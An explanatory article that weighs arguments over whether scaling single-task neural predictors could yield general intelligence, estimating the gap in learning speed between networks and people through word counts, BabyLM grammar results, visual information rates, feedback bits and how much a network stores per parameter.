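# Scaling single-task neural predictors to general intelligence, and the gap in learning speed between networks and brains

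## What is a single-task predictor, and why doubt that it could become generally intelligent?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest networks have trillions of them. People often loosely compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction where one brain cell signals to another. Engineers start the parameters at random values, then train the network by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. A network trained to reduce error on one kind of prediction, such as the label of an image, the next word of a text, or the best move in a game, is a single-task predictor.

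The best of these systems now do much expert work, but they usually need far more examples than a person does to reach the same skill, which researchers call low sample efficiency. Researchers disagree about what this implies. Some think that scaling, which means building larger networks and training them on more data with more computing power, will never make a single-task predictor generally intelligent, meaning able to take up almost any task that a person can. Others think scaling may be most of what is needed.

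### How a network learns by prediction

A network that labels photographs of fruit receives each photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point, and it outputs a probability for each possible label. During training, a program computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer. If the network gives "banana" a probability of 0.10 for a photograph of a banana, this loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

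Next comes the correction. For every parameter, calculus gives the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that one number changed slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step downhill:

new parameter = old parameter − (step size × slope)

The same photograph now gets a probability of, say, 0.11 and a loss of 2.21. The program repeats the cycle with other photographs, thousands or millions of times. Each step has to be small, because a change big enough to fit one photograph perfectly would disrupt the outputs for the rest. This is one reason training uses so many examples. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, gives a figure of 1,000 banana photographs for training a network to classify bananas with 91% accuracy, and asks whether that network would recognise a cartoon banana. Researchers use the term generalisation for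 success on inputs unlike the training examples.

A next-word predictor goes through the same cycle with text. A language model reads and predicts tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Given "The cat sat on the", it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Because the text already contains the right answer, nobody has to label anything, and engineers can train on as much writing as they can collect.

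For a language model this is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards. The model takes an action, such as answering a mathematics problem, a program scores the result, and the parameters change to make high-scoring actions more likely. A trained language model can also pick up a new task from its input while its parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, only to predict the next word of internet text, yet it could unscramble anagrams or translate after a few examples in its input. This result is central to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In-context learning is much faster than training, but unlike training it has no effect beyond a single input, and much of the dispute is about which of the two to compare with human learning.

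### Two meanings of intelligence

People in this dispute often confuse two quantities that are both called "intelligence". One is performance across many tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If a machine performs well across that range, they wrote, "that is all that matters". They thought that including resource limits in the definition would be either superfluous or wrong.

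The other quantity is the rate at which a system gains skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Measuring it requires accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it received, the range of tasks it covers and how much those tasks differ from anything it has met. By this definition, if two systems are equally skilled, the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice is more intelligent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this with the classroom, where "gifted" more often means a fast learner than a "walking encyclopedia".

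The definitions of general intelligence by performance and by learning efficiency overlap because, as Chollet observes, a truly general system would have to cope with tasks nobody anticipated, and its performance on those would depend on learning. Each definition also has a weakness as a test. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a performance definition can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet it, while the learning-efficiency definition can end up measuring aptitude for the one class of puzzle that Chollet designed to go with it. The choice still matters because slow learning is only a practical drawback under the performance definition, whereas under Chollet's it makes a system unintelligent however much it can do.

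### A strong chess player that learns slowly

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the laboratory DeepMind, shows how far skill and learning speed can come apart. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with the rules of chess and a network with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win). The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and these yield a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with the result z, training lowers this loss:

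loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those produced by the search. The third discourages large parameters, where θ stands for all the parameters and c is a small constant. So although AlphaZero is trained by reinforcement learning, it is also a single-task predictor, because it predicts who will win and which move a longer search would select.

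AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, on more than 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. No person has ever learned chess in so little time, but people learn from far fewer games. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

The skill also did not carry over to other games. Silver and colleagues used the same general training algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Part of this failure is due to format. The chess network chooses among 4,672 coded moves on an 8-by-8 board, whereas Go has 361 points and a pass, so the chess network has no output that stands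 for a Go move. Language models do not have this limitation, because text can express almost any task, so AlphaZero is weak evidence about their capacity for transfer, which is the help that learning one task gives with another.

Chollet describes two ways to produce skill without general ability. Engineers can write in the knowledge themselves, as IBM did for Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Or they can supply practically unlimited training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores the right action for each situation and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Given enough data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else. People tend to overlook the possibility of skill without general ability because skill is such a reliable sign of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born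 knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, whereas a machine may have acquired the skill in another way. Chollet also thought that the neural networks of 2019, before GPT-3, were close to the lookup table.

### The case against scaling

The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. A predictor acquires only what its task rewards.
2. It acquires even that slowly.
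3. Brains are broad and fast: one person can learn a great many unrelated skills, each from little experience.
4. Scale changes neither the narrowness nor the slowness.

Therefore scaling single-task predictors will not produce general intelligence.

Training can build only abilities that lower the loss, because only the slope of the loss changes the parameters. A task can reward fewer abilities than people expect. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a champion chess program would need planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning, because human players use them. Chollet recounts that Deep Blue won by taking shortcuts instead, and that its makers learned little about human thought.

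Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) illustrates the difference in learning speed by estimating that a leading language model trains on close to a million times as many words as a person meets before adulthood. The fourth premise matters most, because without it the others describe only current networks. Patel supports it with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. He calculates from this formula that extra size cannot make up the difference. Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) adds the practical objection that many skills lack large numbers of recorded examples (therapists, for instance, seldom record their sessions, for privacy reasons), and that a slow learner is always out of date when conditions keep changing.

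The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, that general intelligence requires fast learning. Bouchard states this premise explicitly and does not count a large stock of slowly learned skills as general intelligence. A reader who prefers Legg and Hutter's definition can accept that networks learn slowly and still reject the conclusion, unless the sceptic can also show that developers will run out of data or money before covering enough tasks.

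### The case for scaling

The opposing argument takes the same form:

1. A rich prediction task contains many tasks.
2. Practice on many tasks teaches fast learning.
3. Greater size and more computing power buy the rest.

Therefore scaling, even on a single prediction task, can produce both breadth and speed.

People who think a single-task predictor could become generally intelligent agree that it acquires only what its task rewards, but they argue that predicting text rewards a wide range of abilities. People's writing contains sums, recipes, legal arguments and quarrels, so a model that predicted all of it as well as a person could would need much of what the writers knew. They also cite in-context learning as evidence that networks can learn quickly. After slow training, GPT-3 could pick up small tasks quickly from its prompt, an ability nobody had built in.

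Branwen distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong form, once engineers have a network design that keeps improving with size, they need only train ever larger versions on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to lower the loss. In the weak form, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind in 2020, size matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece. Branwen had long doubted the strong form because training might need more text than exists, and because networks might keep absorbing surface facts without ever reaching abstraction, or abstraction might require a different design. GPT-3's results persuaded Branwen that these worries had been mistaken, though Branwen admitted not knowing what abilities a further fall in the loss would bring.

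### Who draws which conclusion

People who agree that the gap is real still disagree about the future. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, believes that the brain runs a learning algorithm nobody has yet discovered, and that once it is found, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. Bouchard expects a long wait because the algorithm is missing, and in November 2025 put the chance of general intelligence before the end of 2032 well below one in a thousand. Patel thinks current networks are on a different learning curve from people but can still automate much office work.

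Branwen, the advocate of scaling, also takes the gap seriously. In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen looks for its cause and doubts one possible explanation, that children can choose what they learn about. Samuel Knoche (2026) challenges the sceptics' comparisons most directly in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*. Knoche argues that most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison, because a teenager learning to drive has years of experience that a new network lacks, and that known methods can close most of the remaining gap by using more computation.

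Different evidence bears on each of these claims:

| Claim in dispute | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Predictors learn slowly and brains learn fast | How much more practice do networks need than people? How much information does each take in? |
| The brain's speed comes from a better way of learning | Do people learn fast because they start with more knowledge? |
| A predictor acquires only what its task rewards, and a rich task rewards a great deal | Can learning one prediction task teach many abilities? |
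| Practice on many tasks teaches fast learning | Does training on many tasks bring breadth and faster learning? How quickly do today's trained models learn something new? |
| Size and computing power can make up the difference | Would a much larger network need much less data? Can a network learn from less experience by imagining and replaying it? |
| General intelligence requires fast learning | Does slow learning matter if developers pay for training only once? |

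## How much more practice do networks need than people?

By the age of 12 or 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. For the whole of childhood, Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million and estimates that leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. A ratio of one million would require 200 trillion tokens, so Patel's "close to a million fold" rounds up for most of that range.

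The companies with the strongest models do not publish how much text they train them on. Meta, which releases its Llama models for anyone to download, reported training Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion in 2025. Those totals are 75,000 and 200,000 times a person's 200 million words. Counting the training text in words instead of tokens lowers every ratio by a quarter.

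These ratios compare amounts of text, not what each learner ends up knowing. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, while after 200 million words most people know one or two languages and one occupation. People also learn from their senses, which a word count omits. So the ratio does not mean that a network would need 50,000 times as many words as a person to learn what that person knows.

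### Games, cars and robot arms

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, a league of the top 200 players in each region. In the first of its two training stages, the network learned to predict what human players did in 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes each, those games amount to 162,000 hours, or 18.5 years of non-stop play.

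The second stage was 44 days of reinforcement learning, in which versions of the program played each other. DeepMind did not report how much game time this involved, but its technical details allow an estimate. Twelve agents trained side by side, each processing about 50,000 steps of play a second. Each step went through training twice, so only 25,000 of them were new. A step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

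12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,300 years

This total covers the whole population of agents, some of which trained mainly to exploit weaknesses in the others. Each agent had about 1,100 years of play. If a person needs 10,000 hours to reach the same league, or a little over one year of non-stop play, then the population played about 12,000 times as much as the person, and one agent about 1,000 times as much. The population figure is defensible because no agent would have become as strong without the others to play against. But there is also a case for the single-agent figure, since human players learn from a community of opponents too, and nobody adds the opponents' practice to a player's own total.

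The ratios for driving are larger but less precise. A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours, or 600 to 900 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. By 2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had covered about 10 billion while supervising the company's software as it steered. Dividing by 900 miles gives ratios of roughly 220,000 for Waymo and 11 million for Tesla. These ratios are rough because a fleet's mileage differs from the amount of driving its network trains on. Cars record many of those miles after the network has learned to drive, and a company doesn't have to train on all of them. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which the fleet total leaves out.

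Patel counts the teenager's 16 years of physical experience as training data and still finds that the car companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles take about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many, which fits Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million miles take fewer than 7 million hours, about 70 times as many, so Patel's claim holds for Waymo only if the simulated miles count too. The companies also have a harder goal than passing a driving test, because they want a car that crashes less often than an experienced adult, using a network small enough to run on the car's own computer.

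Patel observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and robots still cannot do complex, open-ended work. If the person needed five hours and the robots one million, the ratio would be 200,000, and the true figure would be higher because the robots have not yet caught up. But the operator can already see, plan and judge how firmly to hold a cup, and only has to learn how the controls move the arm, while the network has to learn all of these things. Robotics is therefore the weakest of the four comparisons as a measure of learning speed, though the practical problem it describes is real.

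### Language models trained on a child's share of words

To compare networks with people on similar amounts of practice, researchers can limit a network to the number of words that a child hears. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers test all the models in the same way.

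The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from across this research. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and children reach adult-like grammar at about five, when they have heard some 50 million words. So the best model was still a few points short of an adult after training on twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard. The shortfall may be larger, because the pooled judgments of 20 adults were right 96% of the time, which Bazin and colleagues think may be the more accurate standard.

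Even so, the gap in grammar is far smaller than the raw word ratio suggests. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. Nearly all of that extra text made little difference to performance on the grammar that BLiMP covers.

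The extra text matters more for other abilities. Every entry in 2025 scored below both the Llama model and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers also found that models trained on so little data do not reliably learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the larger word limit. So in-context learning, the fast learning that advocates of scaling point to, has so far appeared only after training on far more language than any child hears.

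Results from the 2026 round are also uneven. On 8 September the leading entry in the 10-million-word track came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that carries out research on its own. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report that this entry and its closest rivals scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, but only 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best score for basic world knowledge in the 100-million-word track was 59.54%, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

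#### Rules that children infer from little evidence

BLiMP covers many constructions that are common in ordinary speech. Linguists have long been more interested in rules that children learn despite almost never hearing a sentence that demonstrates them. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of four such rules and trains networks on 10 to 100 million words. The smaller training sets are mostly transcribed speech.

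One rule concerns words like "herself". "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not, even though the sentence mentions a boy. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 53% on this rule after training on 10 million words and 73% after 100 million. Children in earlier experiments were right 58% of the time at about age four and 89% at age six.

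Yang and colleagues say the networks level off near 75%. In their child-scale results, the score was still climbing, from 62% at 50 million words to 73% at 100 million, so those results alone do not establish a plateau. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with the same design, is better evidence. It scored only 78% after training on 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 7 billion words. But the far larger GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test, so next-word prediction can eventually lead to the rule.

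Yes-or-no questions show a sharper difference. To turn "The man who is tall can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. The transformers scored 55% with 10 million words and 52% with 100 million, so ten times the text did not help. Children improved from 38% to 80% between the ages of three and six. GPT-2 reached 79%. If these scores were comparable, a network would have needed about 7 billion words to do what a child does with at most 60 million, more than 100 times as many.

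That figure is rough because the tests differ. The children had to produce sentences or act them out with toys, while each network only had to rate one sentence above another. Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly. Still, a ratio in the hundreds for one rule of grammar is a much better estimate of relative learning speed than 50,000 or 500,000, because it refers to a particular skill.

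To find out what the networks lacked, the researchers also removed every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules. This had no consistent effect on the scores, so children's advantage here probably doesn't come from a few extra examples. The researchers then tried three ways of giving a network a head start, including practice on nested brackets and information about sentence structure. These raised scores on broad grammar tests but did not reliably help with the four rules.

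#### What the words contain

Children might learn quickly because adults speak to them simply, but the evidence is mixed. Bazin and colleagues point to models that scored the same on BLiMP whether trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. But Yang, Bisazza and their co-authors found that text resembling a child's experience worked better than Wikipedia for three of their four rules.

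Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained separate models on the speech recorded in each of 20 homes. The recordings came from cameras that children wore between the ages of six months and three years, and the transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens. On a grammar test with simple vocabulary, where guessing scores 50%, one type of model averaged 55% when trained on a single family and 67% when trained on all 20 families' combined 2.8 million tokens. Every model scored at chance on world knowledge.

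Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. Part of this was chance, since retraining the same model from a different random start could change its score by as much. But Feng and colleagues also found that features of the speech, such as how varied its sentence patterns were, helped to predict how well a model would do. A network may therefore learn more from 700,000 words from one home than from 700,000 from another, a difference that a word count doesn't capture.

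We cannot use these models to measure how far networks lag behind the children who wore the cameras. At 2,000 words an hour, even the largest transcript covers only about a month of a toddler's waking life. The child also saw what people were talking about, while the model had only the text.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The amount of practice a learner needs depends heavily on the level of performance required. On BLiMP, going from 81% to 86% took ten times as many words. The ratio of network to human practice is therefore ten times larger if the network's target is 86% rather than 81%, even though the way it learns hasn't changed. The same problem affects comparisons between self-driving cars and teenagers, because the car must outperform experienced adults while the teenager has only just passed a test.

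Both learners should also start with similar knowledge. Counting the teenager's 16 years of experience as practice lowers the ratio for Tesla from 11 million to 3,600. Patel argues that a gap remains even after pretraining. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes to teach a model another office skill, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without that many teachers. This comparison is fairer because neither learner starts from nothing, although Patel does not measure how much each already knows about the new skill.

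Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as one sample. A model in BabyLM's larger track may read its 100 million words up to ten times, for a total of a billion words. The organisers set this limit in 2025, after models in the previous round had improved with more rereading. The change makes scores from different years hard to compare. The 86% on BLiMP dates from 2024, before the limit. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May was 80.75%.

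In the early rounds the organisers allowed unlimited rereading because people can also revisit their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers never justified this assumption about how children learn grammar. If remembering a sentence counts as hearing it again, a child's total exceeds 100 million words by a large but unknown amount.

Reinforcement learning raises the same question about practice problems. Patel notes that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a language model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each one. The student and the model have had equal practice if we count each problem as one sample, but the model has had at least a hundred times more if we count each attempt.

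## How much information do brains and networks take in?

The number of words or games a learner has seen doesn't measure how much information each one provides. Information theory measures this in a common unit, the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The number of bits differs greatly depending on whether one counts the information that reaches the learner, the information that feedback gives about its mistakes, or the information it stores.

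### What the eyes take in

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks word counts give the wrong impression, because a small child has taken in far more data than a language model. In a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. His other assumptions appear in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and a language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each:

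child: 20 million bytes × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

The child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the text contains, even though a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and acting in it, rather than through language.

Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, so 20 megabytes a second means 80 bits a second for every fibre. Measurements in animals are much lower. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits a second for the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages of 13 and 21 for two groups of these cells in guinea pigs, and only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light. Ten bits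 a second is a reasonable middle value. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% to the total instead of doubling it. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds:

1,000,000 fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 × 200,000,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Text collections have grown since LeCun's estimate, and Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, and a token averages four characters. At four bits a token, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. A 12-year-old has taken in about 15 times as much information through the eyes as the text contains, and a four-year-old about four times as much.

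LeCun has since reduced his estimate. In a 2026 talk covered by The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said that a four-year-old's visual data and all the text on the internet each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The visual data works out at 7 bits a second per fibre, in line with the animal measurements.

Fifteen is still probably too high, because the two sides of the comparison treat repetition differently. The text figure includes only what a reader could not have predicted, while the visual figure treats every fibre's signal as new and counts the same view of a child's bedroom again every second. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* describes using the signals of retinal cells to try to work out the path of a moving object. After the first few cells, each extra one added almost nothing.

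LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it contains a lot of information about how the world works. But a bit count is a poor measure of that information, because a screen of random static contains more bits than any film and teaches a viewer nothing. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses a related problem for networks trained on video, which is that most of the fine detail in the next frame is unpredictable. LeCun therefore wants networks to predict a simplified description of the scene instead of every pixel. If he is right, a good learner should ignore most of the bits in his estimate.

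### From a billion bits a second to ten

The result also depends on where one counts along the path from eye to action. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) compare what the eye takes in with what people act on. A cone, one of the eye's light-sensing cells, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can collect about 1.6 billion bits a second. People act on only about 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, types two words a second, which is 10 bits a second at five characters a word and one bit a character.

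Feats of pure memory give rates similar to typing, so the typist's fingers don't set the limit. One record holder memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. Another memorised a shuffled deck of cards, which holds 226 bits, in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's estimates for reading are higher, at 28 to 45 bits a second, so ten bits a second is only a rough order of magnitude.

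*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty a person can remove each second about the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not count. The rate therefore describes how fast people can use information, but does not directly measure how much their brains change as a result.

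Estimates for the middle of the path also vary. *The restless brain* estimates that a million bits leave the retina each second, a twelfth of the corrected figure above, and that only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. The table below multiplies each rate by 200 million waking seconds and compares each total with the text collection of 40 trillion tokens.

| Where one counts | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with the text |
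|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves, at LeCun's 2024 rate | 160 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, corrected | 12 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 times as much |
| Leaving the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | about the same |
| Reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹² | one 80th |
| Guiding behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ | one 80,000th |

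A comparison of learning should count information where experience changes the brain's synapses, but nobody knows the rate there. Zheng and Meister suspect that it is low. To address the objection that the brain also learns from images a person never consciously notices, they estimate how much kittens learned in an experiment where researchers raised them among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

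That calculation works for simple statistics that are the same all over the field of view, such as the angles of edges. But a child watching the world also learns what dogs look like and what happens when a cup tips over, and this knowledge would take far more than a few bits to describe. So ten bits a second is not a safe upper limit on what people learn by looking.

### What blind and deaf people show

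In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that large amounts of sensory data cannot be what makes humans smart, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel cites no studies, but the point about blindness is hard to dispute, since people blind from birth become lawyers, programmers and mathematicians.

Patel also gives a much lower sensory total, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, without showing the calculation. At four bits each, even 500 billion tokens would be 2 × 10¹² bits, about a thousandth of the corrected figure for the optic nerves. That is close to the table's total for the visual cortex, so this difference too may arise from counting bits at different points in the visual pathway.

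The evidence from deafness is weaker. Patel claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than the 200 million a hearing person takes in during childhood. But a deaf child whose parents sign is exposed to a full language from birth, and there is no obvious reason why that child should take in less language. Deaf children who get neither speech nor sign in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar, which suggests that exposure to language matters a great deal, whichever sense it comes through.

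Deafblind people seem to offer the strongest case. The celebrated author Helen Keller is the most famous example, but a misleading one, because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. At 12 million bits a second, she had by then taken in roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits by eye, more than the whole text collection holds. People deafblind from birth would be a better test, but they are rare, and many have other medical conditions that also affect learning.

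LeCun's supporters could reply that blind children still learn from the world through touch, hearing and movement. This supports his view that learning requires more than text, but the strength of the reply depends on how much data those senses carry, for which there are no good figures. If they carried as many bits as sight, a blind child would take in half as much data as a sighted one. If they carried 1% as many, a blind 12-year-old would have taken in about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of what the text collection holds, and would still have learned far more quickly than a network.

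Another possible reply is that the senses overlap. A child can learn that a ball is round by looking at it or by holding it, so losing one sense does little to limit what the child can learn. This explains well what blind people can do, but it implies that most visual data repeats what a child could learn from a much smaller stream. Blind people also learn from sighted people's descriptions, but that reply weakens LeCun's argument because it attributes much of their learning to language.

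So the amount of visual data does not explain why people learn quickly. But this evidence doesn't show that a person could become intelligent without any sensory experience, since every intelligent person has had a body and at least some working senses.

### How much the feedback reveals

A learner also needs feedback on how its predictions or actions were wrong. A network that predicts the next token gets this feedback at every token. At an average of four bits a token, an article of 1,000 tokens provides about 4,000 bits of feedback. Some of this is useless, because nobody could have predicted details such as the name a novelist picks for a character.

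Reinforcement learning often supplies much less. Suppose a program marks each attempt at a problem only as a pass or a fail. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one mark is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, each mark carries one bit, the most a pass-or-fail mark can carry. At 1%, a pass is a surprise worth 6.6 bits, but 99 times out of 100 the model receives a fail, which it could have expected and which is worth only 0.0145 bits:

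0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

The formula does not include the length of the attempt, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer still gets 0.08 bits on average. Predicting 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would give it 40,000 bits, 500,000 times as much.

If the model never succeeds, p is zero and so is the information. Patel likewise says that reinforcement learning works only if the model already has some chance of finding the correct solution, which is one reason developers pay experts to write examples. The formula also explains why developers have a model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. A thousand attempts at a success rate of 1% yield about 80 bits.

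Eighty bits can still be valuable, because ten are enough to pick one strategy out of 1,024. A model that already has many abilities after pretraining may therefore need little feedback to learn which one to use. The bits in a reward also concern exactly what the developer wants, whereas many of the bits in text only specify which of two equally good words was used.

Developers can get more feedback from each attempt by scoring the individual steps. The chess program AlphaZero goes further by learning from the search it runs before every move, as well as from the result of the game. The search uses extra computation to produce detailed feedback on each position. As LeCun notes in his conversation with Manyika, a program has to play a whole game before the result shows whether its moves were good. That result is a win, draw or loss, which carries at most 1.6 bits.

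#### Horizon length

Ajeya Cotra described the same problem in units of time in a 2020 draft report, which forecast when AI might transform the economy. Cotra's term "horizon length" means how long a model has to run before its trainers can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Cotra measured this in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second. The total experience needed for training is then:

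total experience = number of samples × horizon length

The horizon can be as short as a second for next-word prediction, but it might be months or years for running a company. If the number of samples stays the same, a horizon 1,000 times longer means training needs 1,000 times as much experience. Similarly, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day has lived about 380 million waking seconds by the age of 18. That allows one lesson per second if feedback arrives every second, but only 6,570 lessons in total if it arrives once a day and 72 if it arrives every three months.

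People learn to manage long projects from fewer than 72 of them, so they must be learning from more than the final results, such as from shorter tasks or from watching how each step turned out. Early readers of Cotra's forecasts disagreed about whether networks could do this too. If skills learned from short-horizon feedback carry over to long projects, training takes far less compute.

Horizon length doesn't measure how informative the feedback is. A detailed review of a failed project can be more informative than a fail mark because it can explain what went wrong. An eight-hour task with a 1% success rate, graded only pass or fail, yields about three millionths of a bit per second of work.

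### How much a learner keeps

Researchers measure how much a network can store by training it on invented data, because they know exactly how much information that data contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. They picked each person's pronoun, date and city of birth, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. There were 67,200 possible dates of birth, so each date carried 16 bits. The facts about one person came to about 48 bits in total.

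The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, but only after 1,000 exposures to each fact. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, networks given 100 exposures to each useful fact stored 20 times less useful information than without the junk. Adding a marker, similar to the name of a trusted website, to the start of each useful passage reduced this loss to a factor of two. These networks therefore needed many repetitions to store isolated facts, partly because they had difficulty distinguishing useful text from junk.

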